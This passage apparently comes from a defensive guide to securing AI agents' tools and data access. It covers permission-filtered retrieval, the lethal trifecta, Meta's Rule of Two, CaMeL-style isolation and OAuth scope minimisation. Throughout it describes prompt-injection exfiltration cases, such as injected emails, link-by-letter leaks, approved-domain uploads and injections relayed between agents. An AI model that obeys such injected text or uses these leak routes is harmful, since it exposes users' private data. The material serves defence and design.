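Wikis and shared documents are usually too large to fit in a prompt, so many features use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software splits the documents into short passages, called chunks, and stores a numerical representation of each one's meaning in a vector database. When a user asks a question, the database finds the chunks closest to it in meaning, and the application adds them to the prompt.

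This search ranks chunks by relevance and does not check who may read them. *Authorization Before Retrieval* (2026) describes the common mistake of retrieving from all the documents and telling the model not to reveal anything confidential. Other text in the prompt can override that instruction.

Help Net Security quotes Rittenhouse and Johnson's general principle as "The model is never the control." They advise limiting the query to the user's permissions at retrieval and filtering the results before they reach the model. The filter should use the access rules the company already has. If a person can't open a record in the normal application, an agent acting for them shouldn't be able to either.

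AWS's article on authorising access gives a worked example. Bob belongs to the sales team and to Project A, and he asks a company chatbot for the status of his project. The search returns one chunk about Project A and another about Project C, which Bob has no right to see. The application prevents a leak as follows:

1. Bob signs in, and the application exchanges proof of his identity for temporary credentials in his name.
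2. The application uses them to ask the document store which folders Bob may read.
3. It sends his question to the vector database, which returns the closest chunks and the location of each source document.
4. It compares each location with Bob's folders and discards the Project C chunk.
5. It gives the model only the Project A chunk.

A simpler design would copy each document's permissions into the vector database as labels and filter on those. AWS considers this insufficient for companies that need strong controls. The database synchronises only periodically, so someone who has lost access to a document may still receive chunks of it, and filtering is difficult when someone belongs to hundreds of groups. Bob's list of folders can also go out of date, because the application may reuse it until his token expires. If a company needs to revoke access immediately, its application should fetch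 the list again for every question.

The sources differ on whether to filter before or after the search. The DZone article recommends filtering first, because restricted text might otherwise influence how a ranking model orders the results. Bob's application filters after the search but before any text reaches the chatbot's model. This keeps restricted text out of the answer, but it could leave Bob with too few results if most of the closest chunks are restricted. A company can do both by using labels to narrow the search and then checking the remaining chunks against the document store.

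The AWS design with department folders filters documents during the search. Separate policy rules determine which departments' documents a user may see, and the system is meant to deny access if the policy service is unavailable. AWS acknowledges that all the documents are still in one shared store, so a fault in the code that builds the filter could expose them. AWS recommends this design for departments within one company and a separate store for each customer when a provider serves several companies.

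Permission filtering does not remove injections, because a document that Bob may read can still contain an attacker's text. The user's permissions may also be much broader than the job requires. In the shop, the user is a staff member who may open any customer's order, so filtering by their permissions would exclude almost nothing. The assistant should see only the orders of the customer who wrote the ticket. A team should therefore treat the user's permissions as an upper limit and restrict access further to what the job needs.

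### Do broad tools make agents more useful?

A product manager could object, with good evidence, that this procedure removes exactly the tools that make agents useful. *Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that had a catalogue of specific tools with agents that had only bash, a command shell in which an agent can run almost any program. The study tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on two benchmarks of office work.

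On TheAgentCompany, which simulates a software company, the shell raised scores by 21.8 to 24.5 percentage points. Opus 4.8, for example, went from 44.9% to 69.4%. On APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and legal work, the shell raised scores by 4.8 to 7.4 points. Agents with only the shell also used 19% to 72% fewer tokens, the units of text that determine much of the cost. Giving them the specific tools as well produced no detectable improvement.

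Mak and colleagues also tried programmatic tool calling, a compromise in which the model writes a short program that can act only through the approved tools. It used fewer tokens than calling those tools one at a time but scored below the shell in every test. They still recommend it where security or compliance rules require a fixed catalogue of tools, and they recommend the shell where a company can isolate whatever the agent runs.

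Isolating the shell may lose some of the benefit, though. The largest gains came on TheAgentCompany, where agents often used the shell to send requests to the company's services. A shell that cannot reach those services is safer but cannot do that work. The study also measured quality and cost, not resistance to attack. For agents connected through MCP, AWS advises assuming that an agent can do anything its entitlements allow, which includes a great deal if it has a shell with network access and live credentials.

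Agents did better with specific tools than with a web browser in *TheMCPCompany* (Esfandiarpoor, Bach and colleagues, 2025). The study adapted tasks from TheAgentCompany and gave some agents only the tools that people had marked as necessary for each task. These agents scored 13.79 points higher on average than agents with a text-based browser and cost 54% less per task. When agents had to search more than 18,000 tools for the ones they needed, the advantage fell to 5.39 points, although GPT-5 did almost as well as when it was given the right tools. This suggests that a short, well-chosen list of tools can help an agent as well as protect it. It doesn't contradict the shell result, because the agents in this study could also run Python code.

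Neither study tests a feature like the shop's assistant. Mak and colleagues built one catalogue of 60 tools for 174 varied tasks, and a shell is particularly useful when a catalogue lacks a function the task needs. The assistant's four operations are known in advance, so it has less to gain from a shell. Even for general work, a shell isn't always the better choice. *MyPCBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a personal computer, found that using bash did not predict success overall. Bash was fast and reliable for reading information but a poor choice when the task had to leave a visible change in an application.

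Trusting a model to prefer narrow tools when it also has broad ones is unlikely to work. *FORTIS* (2026) tests whether models choose the least powerful tool that will do the job when nobody is attacking them. Some models chose broader tools because those tools required fewer arguments. Others used a tool that covers many records when they could have called a narrow one several times. If the shop kept run_sql as a backup, a question about three orders might lead the assistant to use it.

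The objection is stronger for general-purpose assistants, because their developers cannot know in advance what users will ask. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a browser agent that a user asks to comment on an issue in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The agent needs only to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent no longer needs write access. Because the minimum permissions depend on the request, a fixed list is either too broad for most requests or too narrow for some, and software may have to change the list during a task. This is much less of a problem for a feature with one stated job.

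Even so, a team will sometimes remove a tool that the feature needs. OpenAI warns that controls that obstruct legitimate work can push people towards less governed alternatives, such as pasting customers' messages into a personal chatbot account. It suggests starting with a clearly defined purpose and expanding access as evidence grows that the limits work. The team can watch for problems using its list of what the feature loses without each removed tool. If the shop's staff keep looking up parcels by hand, the team can add the courier's status to get_order without giving the assistant access to the whole web.

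## Which tools and data sources should not be combined?

A set of tools can be dangerous even when a team has a good reason for including each one. Suppose a research assistant has three tools: one reads the user's incoming mail, one searches the company's documents and one fetches web pages. All three only read, so a reviewer who checks them one at a time might approve each. But an attacker can send the user an email that instructs the agent to look up the price in a draft contract, then fetch a page on the attacker's site with the price in the URL. If the agent obeys, its page request sends the price to the attacker's server.

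Checking combinations one by one soon becomes impractical. The online shop's nine candidate tools form 36 pairs and 84 groups of three. It is quicker to label each tool with a few properties and then check which properties the whole set has.

### The lethal trifecta

The best-known combination to avoid was described by Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection". *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns against giving an agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a means of external communication that could carry data out. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, fetch the private data and send it to the attacker. If any one is missing, this kind of theft fails because the attacker can't give the agent instructions, there is no private data to steal, or the agent can't send the data out.

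A single tool or connector can have more than one of these properties. An email inbox has two, and the GitHub server in the Invariant Labs demonstration had all three.

According to Willison, companies usually fix such holes in their own products by blocking the route by which data could leak. They cannot do this for customers who combine tools from different sources, which MCP encourages. A product team that connects two vendors' tools has the same problem, because each vendor may have secured its own product but neither has checked the two together.

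In a later post, Willison recommends cutting off external communication, which he considers the easiest of the three to restrict without making the agent far less useful. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which began rolling out to personal accounts in June 2026, takes this approach by limiting outbound network requests. OpenAI acknowledges that injections can still reach the model and make its answers wrong.

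### Meta's Rule of Two

The trifecta covers only data theft. An agent that reads strangers' email and can delete files is dangerous even if it can't send anything. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers this case too. It draws on the trifecta and on Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, an older rule for browser code that warns against combining untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

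Under Meta's rule, an agent should have no more than two of the following properties within a session, until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something that lasts beyond the conversation, such as a file or an order. A new session starts with a fresh context that contains no text from the previous one.

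The rule permits three pairs. Meta illustrates each with a mail assistant and one other hypothetical agent.

| Pair | Mail assistant | Other example |
|---|---|---|
| AB, with C restricted | Sends only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | A travel assistant searches the web and holds the user's details, but needs confirmation for every booking and cannot open web addresses it made up |
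| AC, with B restricted | Has no sensitive data, for instance because it runs in a test environment | A research assistant browses freely and fills in forms, in an isolated browser without the user's logins |
| BC, with A restricted | Reads mail only from trustworthy senders | A coding agent changes production systems but reads only material whose authors have passed a filter |

An agent can also move from one pair to another during a session. In Meta's example, an agent starts with AC and browses the internet. Before it opens any internal system, the software turns off the agent's ability to communicate. The switch has to be one-way because the web text is still in the model's context. If communication came back on, an instruction in that text could make the agent send out whatever it had since read. Ordinary code rather than the model should control the switch, since an injection could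 make the model reverse it.

Some jobs require an agent to have all three properties in one session. Meta says such an agent should not operate autonomously and needs supervision, through human approval of its actions or another reliable form of validation.

The two rules give different answers for an agent that reads public bug reports and can restart a production server but sees no private data. The lack of private data puts it outside the trifecta. Under the Rule of Two, it has all three properties and needs supervision, because the server is a sensitive system and restarting it changes state. The Rule of Two therefore covers a broader range of risks. It is also more permissive, since it allows all three properties under supervision, while Willison advises people who assemble their own tools to avoid the trifecta entirely.

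In security guidance from September 2026, Rittenhouse and Johnson advise against letting any one component have all three of Willison's properties, according to Help Net Security. Applying the limit to each component suits a product with several agents, where "session" can be ambiguous.

### Weak points in the Rule of Two

Willison welcomed the Rule of Two but soon found a problem with it. Meta's original diagram labelled every pair "safe", including AC, in which an agent reads untrusted content and can change state. Willison pointed out in *Prompt injection* (2025) that such an agent may do harm without seeing any private data. He added that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

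Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B includes any sensitive system as well as private data. An AC agent can therefore write to and communicate with any system except those that matter to its user's security. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection, but it makes the rule depend on which systems a team considers sensitive. Suppose an agent sorts comments on a company's public blog and can hide the abusive ones. The team might decide that the agent has no access to private data and label it AC. A comment containing an injected prompt could then make the agent hide every complaint about the company's products. The safest reading is that a system is sensitive if the team would mind an attacker altering it. Almost any useful tool with write access then gives an agent both B and C, so an agent that also reads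 untrusted content needs supervision.

The BC pair depends on correctly identifying trustworthy input, but as with internal wikis, the person who delivers a text may not have written it. A mail assistant that reads only messages from close friends is still exposed if an attacker takes over a friend's account or a friend forwards a stranger's email.

An AB agent can still give its user false information. Meta treats this as a less serious outcome, which the rule doesn't address. That is fair for many products, but a false answer about a payment or a medicine could cause more harm than a leaked email.

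The rule also doesn't limit how much data an agent can access. An agent has property B whether it can open one customer's order or the whole customer database, so it could satisfy the rule with access to thousands of files it never needs. Meta calls the rule "a supplement — and not a substitute" for principles such as least privilege. A team should therefore remove unnecessary tools first, then test the remaining combination against the rule.

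Neither Willison nor Meta presents an experiment showing that teams who follow these rules suffer fewer attacks. They argue from the steps an attack needs and from the many demonstrated attacks that followed those steps.

Some developers now think a well-defended model can safely have all three properties. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode", in which its coding agent works without asking the user to approve each step, the default for most Claude Code plans. One member of the Claude Code team joked that the announcement should have been titled "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison reports that a testing company commissioned by Anthropic attempted 720 attacks across 72 scenarios, and none succeeded against three Claude models in this mode.

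Willison asked for more independent confirmation. He suggested testing a malicious software package whose instructions tell the agent to download some files before running its tests, a normal requirement for a package. As with the browser tests of Opus 5, some scenarios could still be vulnerable even though no attack succeeded. The result is still a good reason to use such a defence, but a weaker one for giving an agent both production passwords and strangers' code.

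### Ways out that are easy to miss

Teams usually recognise an email tool as external communication, but other routes are harder to spot. Willison warns about web requests, automatically loaded images and links that the user clicks.

Limiting which addresses an agent may request doesn't always stop it from leaking private data. Anthropic's web-fetching tool for Claude could open only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that were linked from a page it had already fetched. An injection therefore couldn't make the agent add private data to an address and visit it, but the agent could still reveal data through its choice of links. In July 2026, Willison described how Ayush Paul exploited this. Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and told the agent to reach the user's profile by spelling out the user's name. Each request revealed one letter,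 and Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer this way. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on fetched pages.

Willison has collected several other examples:

- Notion's agent had a web search tool that accepted addresses as well as search terms. Hidden text in a PDF could make the agent put a client list into a "search".
- Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent for office work, could contact only approved domains, but Anthropic's own service was one of them. An attacker could supply a key to the attacker's own account there and have the agent upload the user's files to it.
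- Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its own user without approval. The message could contain images that leaked data when the user opened it.
- Salesforce blocked images from unapproved domains, but one approved domain had expired. Researchers bought it and received customer details.

In all four products the destination looked safe because it was a search engine, the vendor, the user or an approved domain. A team reviewing a tool for property C should therefore ask whether anyone outside could observe something the model chose, including search terms and the order in which the agent opens links. If so, the tool can communicate externally, even if it is described as read-only.

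### Testing the support assistant

The online shop kept four of its nine candidate tools. The table shows which properties each one has.

| Tool | A: untrusted input | B: sensitive access | C: change or communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| read_ticket | Yes, the customer writes the ticket | Yes, it may contain personal details | No |
| search_help_pages | No, if only staff write the pages and they contain no pasted text from outsiders | No, the pages are public | No, if the search stays within the shop's own system |
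| get_order | No, if it omits text that customers type, such as delivery instructions | Yes, it returns a customer's purchases | No |
| draft_reply | No | No | Yes, it saves text that staff may send |
| All four together | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Even these four tools together have all three properties. The assistant complies with the Rule of Two only because a staff member checks each draft before sending it. If the shop removed that check to answer customers overnight, it would need to redesign both the tools and the sending step.

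The shop can reduce the danger by restricting the tools to the customer who submitted the ticket. When a staff member opens a ticket, ordinary code records which account it belongs to. The get_order tool then returns only that account's orders. The draft_reply tool has no recipient field, so a reply can go only to that customer. An attacker who submits a malicious ticket can therefore obtain, at most, details of their own purchases.

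The combination still has properties A, B and C, but the private data now belongs to the person who wrote the ticket and will receive the answer. The Rule of Two does not account for whose data it is, although this matters a great deal in customer service.

Binding relies on the shop correctly identifying the customer, so someone who has taken over a customer's account will still get that customer's order details. The ticket may also contain text the customer didn't write. For example, a customer might paste in a suspicious delivery message and ask whether it is genuine. An injection in that message could make the assistant draft a reply telling the customer to pay a fee on a fraudulent site. Binding wouldn't prevent this, because the reply would go to the right person and contain nobody else's data.

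An injection can also target the staff. The assistant can add comments for them to a draft, and a malicious ticket might make it write that a manager has already approved a refund. The assistant has no refund tool, but a staff member who believes the comment could issue the refund. The shop should label these comments as written by the assistant and require staff to confirm any approval in the refund system. Code could also remove links to outside sites from drafts.

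### Six ways to split a feature

When a feature needs all three properties, its developers can often divide the work so that no single model context (the text a model receives in one run) has them all. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to limit what an injection can reach. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action. The paper supports the patterns with ten case studies rather than measured attack rates.

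The action-selector pattern gives the model the least freedom. The model reads a request, picks an action from a fixed list and never sees the result. A shop's chatbot could answer "Where is my parcel?" by showing a link to the customer's last order. Because the model never reads the order record, it can't be influenced by an injection there, but it can't explain a delay either. The chatbot also fails on any request its developers didn't foresee.

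In plan-then-execute, the model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any outside data. If a user asks it to email today's schedule to their boss, it plans to read the calendar and then send an email to the boss's address. A malicious calendar entry can't add another call or change that address, though it can rewrite the email's text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect little loss of usefulness for most mail and calendar tasks, because incoming messages should rarely decide what the assistant does next. The pattern is less suitable for an investigation in which each result determines the next step. Broad tools can also be dangerous under a fixed plan. An agent that planned only to find and move files could move sensitive ones to a public network drive.

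The map-reduce pattern uses a separate, isolated model run for each document. To collect this month's invoices, each run reads one file and returns only "yes" or "no", and a later step emails the matching files to the accounts department. A malicious file can get itself wrongly included but cannot affect how the agent handles the others. The method works only if the task divides into independent pieces and the developers can decide on the possible answers in advance. For example, a product recommender that sorts reviews by price and ease of use may miss a serious complaint about something else.

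Willison proposed the dual LLM pattern in 2023. A privileged model plans the work and calls tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. The quarantined model's answer is stored in a variable, which the privileged model can pass to a tool without seeing the contents. Ordinary software fills in the value when the tool runs. An injected email therefore cannot choose a tool, but it can alter what the variable contains. If the quarantined model drafts a reply, the draft may include private information from other messages the model was given, or a new injection aimed at the recipient's agent. The privileged model also can't adjust its plan based on text it hasn't seen. For example, it can't check whether the meeting notes it found are a year old and look for newer ones.

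Code-then-execute extends this idea by having the model write a complete program before it reads the data. A program can contain loops and conditions, so it can handle more tasks than a fixed list of calls, and software can trace where each value came from. But the model has to anticipate what it might find, and an injection can still change the text of an email the program sends.

Context minimisation deals with malicious text in the user's own request. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a customer who asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and tries to make it offer a huge discount. The model first turns the request into a database query. The software then deletes the customer's message, and the model writes its answer from what remains. This removes the demand for a discount, along with anything useful that didn't fit into the query. The protection fails if the model's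 intermediate summary repeats the attacker's words. To prevent this in a medical chatbot, the paper proposes recording symptoms in a rigid form with no space for free text.

Forms like this need tight limits. For coding agents, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) suggests a quarantined model that converts outside documentation into a formal description, with names of at most 30 characters. In his post on the paper, Willison doubts that even this is safe, because an attacker could name a function `run_rm_dash_rf_for_compliance`, which fits the limit and hints at a command that deletes files.

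The shop could combine several of these ideas so that no model run has all three properties. One run would read the ticket and return only a topic from a fixed list and an order number from the customer's account. Code would load that order and the relevant help page. Another run would then draft the reply without seeing the ticket.

This would make the replies worse. If a customer explained that a late jacket was a present for Saturday, the draft could give the delivery date but not address the problem. As long as staff check every draft and the tools are bound to one customer, the shop probably gains too little to justify worse replies. The split would make more sense for automatic overnight replies to routine questions, such as when an order will arrive.

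### CaMeL

The most complete version of these patterns is CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2025. It combines the two separate models with a written program, then adds labels to every value the program handles. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, illustrate such a program with a task that finds Bob's address in a channel's messages and tells him about a meeting. CaMeL would handle it as follows:

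1. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is the software that runs the program, fetches the messages without showing them to the privileged model.
3. The quarantined model extracts Bob's address from the messages.
4. The interpreter labels the address with its source and with who may read it.
5. Before the message goes out, a policy check uses the labels to allow or refuse the call.

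Suppose an attacker has posted a false address for Bob in the channel. The quarantined model may extract it, and the program will then try to send the message to the attacker. The attacker has changed one of the program's values but not its steps. A policy that refuses recipients taken from untrusted messages will stop the call. It will also stop the call when the address is genuine, because that address came from the same channel. The developers must relax the policy, have someone confirm the address, or look Bob up in a staff directory.

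This is one reason CaMeL fails some legitimate tasks. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) report that it completed 67% of tasks on AgentDojo, the simulated office benchmark. Their reference for this figure leads to a different paper, so the figure is best treated as approximate. They blame many of the failures on policies that treat all untrusted inputs as equally risky. They also estimate that using two models roughly doubles model calls. A large company would have to maintain policies for hundreds of tools.

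More recent tests suggest that better models reduce the loss in completed tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in systems where one agent delegates work to others. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and 0.0% with a revised version, multi-CaMeL. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks, but the loss was modest for the strongest models.

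Despite the 0.2% average, there is a serious weakness in how agents pass text to each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a system to summarise some job applications and send the summary to Julie on Slack. They had planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address. One agent read the database, and a coordinating agent summarised the result. Both treated the text as data, as CaMeL requires. But the coordinator put the summary into its request to a third agent, which handled messages. That agent treated the whole request as trusted instructions and sent the email to the attacker as well as the message to Julie.

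Multi-CaMeL prevents this by sending instructions and data through separate channels. The same problem can affect any feature that a team splits into several agents. If one agent's output becomes part of another's instructions, an injection in that output can reach the second agent, and the split gives much less protection than it appears to.

Low attack rates on AgentDojo are weak evidence for CaMeL's strength. *APPA* (2026), a study of a related defence, left the benchmark out because frontier models now resist its standard injections without any extra protection. The better argument for CaMeL is that, in a single agent, its structure prevents text returned by a tool from adding steps to the program. However, *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical treatment of such systems, identifies holes in how CaMeL controls the flow of information. Tallam and Miller describe another kind of leak,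 in which a program makes one harmless web request for each unit of a secret number, so an observer can learn the number by counting the requests. CaMeL also treats the user's prompt as trusted, so it does not protect a user who unknowingly pastes in an attack.

CaMeL checks its policies when the program reaches each tool call, so a long task may fail at the last step after the company has paid for all the earlier ones. To avoid this, Nikolaou and colleagues check the whole program before it runs and ask the model to repair any step that would break a policy.

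In the published work described here, researchers were still mainly the ones extending CaMeL in 2026. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts it to agents that operate a graphical interface, using a planner that writes the possible branches before it sees the screen. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, identifies a separate line of research on how an agent can finish a task after a restriction blocks its original route. These papers show interest among researchers but are not evidence of use in commercial products.

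A team can adopt part of the approach without building all of CaMeL. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) finds that confining sensitive tool calls to particular agents can reduce the usefulness lost to information-flow controls. The analysis did not use a language model, so it shows the effect of the system's arrangement but not how well a model would work within it.

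## How narrowly can a single tool be limited?

Two tools with the same name can carry different risks. If get_order accepts any order number and connects with a company-wide key, an attacker who controls the agent can read every customer's purchases. The online shop's version opens only the orders of the customer who wrote the ticket, and the assistant can still do its job just as well. The table below applies six kinds of limit to the shop's tools and to some it might consider later.

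| Limit | Broad tool | Narrow replacement | Harm still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | manage_order reads, changes and cancels orders | get_order reads, and propose_refund adds a request to a staff queue | Misleading requests in the queue |
| Records | run_sql reads every table its credential opens | get_order reads one customer's orders | A leak of that customer's orders |
| Arguments | send_email writes to any address | draft_reply has no recipient argument | A harmful draft to the right person |
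| Fields returned | get_customer returns the whole record | check_return_period returns yes or no | A correct answer used misleadingly |
| Call rate | get_order runs without limit | get_order opens at most five orders per ticket | A slow leak over many tickets |
| Network destination | fetch_url opens any address | get_tracking contacts one courier | An injection in the courier's text |

Software outside the model has to enforce each limit. OpenAI advises placing a control as close as possible to the effect it limits, so a payment service should itself refuse refunds above a threshold. If only the agent's software checks the amount, refunds requested through any other route go unchecked.

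### Operations and records

Reading, proposing, writing and deleting should be separate permissions, even when a vendor packages them as one tool. Proposing means preparing a change that has no effect until someone else acts on it, such as the draft emails that Google's own MCP servers can create in Gmail. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, recommends the same division for agents that manage servers. He suggests letting such an agent prepare a change, which then goes through the same review as an engineer's.

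A read or write permission can grow after a team approves it. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) describes separate switches for the read and write actions of apps connected to ChatGPT. Turning on all read actions also selects a setting that enables any read action added later. A company can keep its grant fixed by choosing the option that disables new actions until an administrator reviews them.

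Tools often have no limit on which files or records they can reach. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, gives two examples. A file tool can open a user's whole home directory when it needs only one project folder, and another tool can retrieve any record from Salesforce, a customer database, when it needs only sales opportunities.

The shop limits get_order in the database query. The model supplies the order number, and the tool's code adds the condition that the order must belong to the customer on the open ticket. If an injection makes the model supply another customer's order number, the query returns nothing. This works only because the code takes the customer's number from the ticket. If the model supplied that number too, an attacker could choose it. The tool should also return the same "not found" answer whether an order doesn't exist or belongs to someone else,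 so nobody can use it to discover real order numbers.

A team can sometimes restrict the account that a vendor's connector uses, even though it can't rewrite the query inside the connector. In its instructions for Claude Tag, which makes Claude available in shared channels, Anthropic warns that anyone in a channel can ask about whatever the connected Google account can access. The setup form offers no choice of scopes. Anthropic notes that a dedicated Google account starts with no access, so Claude can read only the folders and calendars that someone shares with that account. In some ChatGPT Enterprise workspaces, administrators can allow or block whole shared drives.

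### Arguments and returned fields

Even when a tool can perform only one operation, the model can choose a harmful recipient, amount or file path. The strictest limit is to remove the argument, as draft_reply does with the recipient. If the model needs to choose the value, code can offer it a short list or check its choice against a rule.

OpenAI calls such rules Parameter Constraints. An administrator can restrict an email tool to recipients at approved domains, or a GitHub tool to the company's own repositories. The rules can also restrict what a tool reads, such as by limiting an email search to messages from approved senders, so that less untrusted content reaches the model. ChatGPT's model can take the rules into account before it proposes a call, so its reply can include the reason a request isn't allowed and suggest one that is.

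Careless rules leave gaps. A rule that allows email to any company address also allows email to a company mailing list with outside members. If a file tool only checks that a path begins with `/project/`, it will accept `/project/../payroll/`, which leads out of the folder. The tool has to work out the path's real location before checking it. With a limit of £50 per refund, 100 calls could still pay out £5,000.

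Developers often return a service's entire record because it takes less work than selecting fields. Sometimes the model needs only an answer that code can work out from the record. For example, code can compare an order's delivery date with the shop's returns policy and tell the model whether the customer can still send the jacket back. This is less flexible, because a "no" alone doesn't help staff decide whether to make an exception for a customer who was in hospital.

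Tools can also fetch less text. OpenAI's apps first search for file names and other basic details, then fetch the contents of only the few files a request needs. OpenAI presents this as a way to reduce traffic to other companies' services, but it also keeps unnecessary text out of the prompt.

### Call rates and network destinations

A rate limit restricts the harm that many individually permitted calls can do together. Thakker describes agents on one engineer's account that spent roughly $500,000 on cloud infrastructure in about 36 hours. He recommends ending a session when it reaches a limit on spending or running time.

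Limiting the number of calls does little to restrict a broad tool, because a single run_sql call can return a whole table. It is better to limit quantities such as rows read or money paid. A patient attacker can still stay below a limit. In a training exercise that Thakker proposes, a support agent leaks other customers' records in its replies to the attacker, a few at a time over a week. Surapani and colleagues name "aggregation bounds", which limit what an agent can accumulate over many calls, as one of the main unresolved problems in agent authorisation.

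Thakker would start with no network access and then allow exact host names, using a firewall or another control that the agent cannot edit. He advises against wildcards that allow every subdomain, because anyone can create a subdomain on some hosting services. He also warns about public package registries, from which coding agents download software. Developers tend to allow these registries, even though anyone can publish there. Using an internal store of reviewed packages removes most of this risk.

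An agent can still leak private data through a request to an approved host, as in the Claude Cowork example, and Thakker doubts that network controls can solve this. The get_tracking tool avoids the problem because its code builds the whole request from the order record. The model can't add anything to the address, so an injection can't use the tool to send data out.

### Whose identity does the call carry?

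A tool call can carry the user's identity, the agent's own identity or both. Thakker rules out lending the agent a person's login, because no one could tell the agent's actions from the person's in the logs, and the agent could access everything that person can.

He recommends always giving the agent its own identity. An agent that sorts all incoming tickets works for the whole business, so it needs only that identity. It can be allowed to read the queue and to change only labels and routing. When an agent does a task for one person, each request should also carry that person's identity, and the service should allow only what both the agent and the person may do. For example, if a staff member may read and cancel orders, and the agent may read orders and help pages, the agent can do nothing but read orders when it acts for that person.

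At the shop, this overlap still covers every customer's orders, so the call also has to identify the task. In a design OpenAI describes, a request creates a task token tied to the user and the running agent. Software then exchanges the token for a short-lived credential limited to one resource and one action. At the shop, that credential could let the assistant read the orders of the customer on one ticket for a few minutes.

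MCP doesn't provide all of this. *AIP* (2026), which proposes an identity system for agents, explains that MCP's OAuth support identifies the program that connects to a server but doesn't record who delegated the work. If one agent passes a job to another, the server can authenticate only the second. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) describes MCP servers that obtain authorisation once, store it and use it for later calls from any agent. If such a server doesn't check who is calling, a stranger's agent that can reach it over the network can use the stored authorisation.

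### Keeping credentials away from the model

A model can repeat anything in its context, so a prompt injection could get it to reveal any password or token there. For this reason, OpenAI keeps the credentials for its apps out of prompts. Its software creates a short-lived access token when a call requires one, holds it in memory during the call and discards it almost immediately afterwards.

An agent can still get a credential that was kept out of its prompt if it has a tool that can read the credential from a file. Thakker's rules for coding agents therefore ban credentials from the agent's environment and stop it from opening files that usually contain them. He also warns about refresh tokens, which software uses to obtain new access tokens. If one is stored beside a short-lived token, an attacker who steals both can keep renewing access.

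A common solution is a credential proxy, a separate program that receives the agent's request, attaches the credential and forwards the request. The agent never holds the credential, so it cannot leak it. But if the proxy attaches a credential to every request, it becomes a confused deputy, and an attacker who controls the agent can use the credential without stealing it.

Thakker has also seen proxies that forward the caller's own token to each service along the way, which gives thieves more places to steal it. Others use one credential for every agent, so the logs can't show which agent acted. Another mistake is storing secrets on the same machine as the agent, which only moves them. A proxy needs to identify each agent, check each request against that agent's permissions and restrict where it can send credentials. Even then, turning off a compromised agent's access at the proxy may not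 stop it immediately. OpenAI notes that tokens already issued can remain valid until they expire or someone revokes them.

### How MiniScope chooses OAuth scopes

When an agent uses services such as Gmail or Slack, the narrowest permission available is often an OAuth scope. Choosing scopes by hand is difficult because services can have dozens of them, and several may permit the same operation. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, present a system that calculates which scopes an agent's plan needs. It works as follows:

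1. The agent submits a plan that lists its intended calls.
2. MiniScope finds the cheapest set of scopes that permits all of them, counting any that the user has already granted.
3. It asks the user to approve any new scopes.
4. The agent makes its calls with a temporary session token.
5. MiniScope checks each call against the granted scopes and, if they permit it, attaches the user's real credential.

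To prepare for the second step, MiniScope arranges each service's scopes in a hierarchy, using the service's documentation of which methods each scope permits. A method is a single operation, such as creating a calendar event. One scope is broader than another if it permits all the same methods and more. Each scope's parent is the broader scope with the fewest methods. Google Calendar's 17 scopes form a single tree under this rule, while Slack's 84 form many small, separate groups.

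Scope names can be misleading. In Google Calendar, "events.owned.readonly" sounds narrower than "events.readonly", but it permits more methods, so MiniScope places it higher in its hierarchy. The example also shows a weakness in the hierarchy, which compares operations but ignores whose records they reach. MiniScope treats the scopes for reading public events and for reading the user's own events as equivalent because they permit the same methods, even though the second can expose private appointments.

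The obvious way to choose scopes is to take the narrowest one for each planned call and combine the results. This can grant too much when several branches of the hierarchy permit the same method, as they do for 24 of Google Calendar's 37 methods. MiniScope instead solves an integer linear program, a type of optimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers. Here each scope *v* has a variable *x*ᵥ, which is 1 if MiniScope selects the scope and 0 if it doesn't. The objective is to

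minimise Σᵥ cost(*v*) · *x*ᵥ

where cost(*v*) is the number of methods that the scope permits. For every planned call *i*, the selection must satisfy the constraint

Σ *x*ᵥ ≥ 1, summed over each *v* for which subtree(*v*) ∩ *S*ᵢ ≠ ∅.

*S*ᵢ is the set of scopes that permit call *i*, and subtree(*v*) contains scope *v* and every narrower scope below it. The constraint requires each call to be covered by at least one selected scope.

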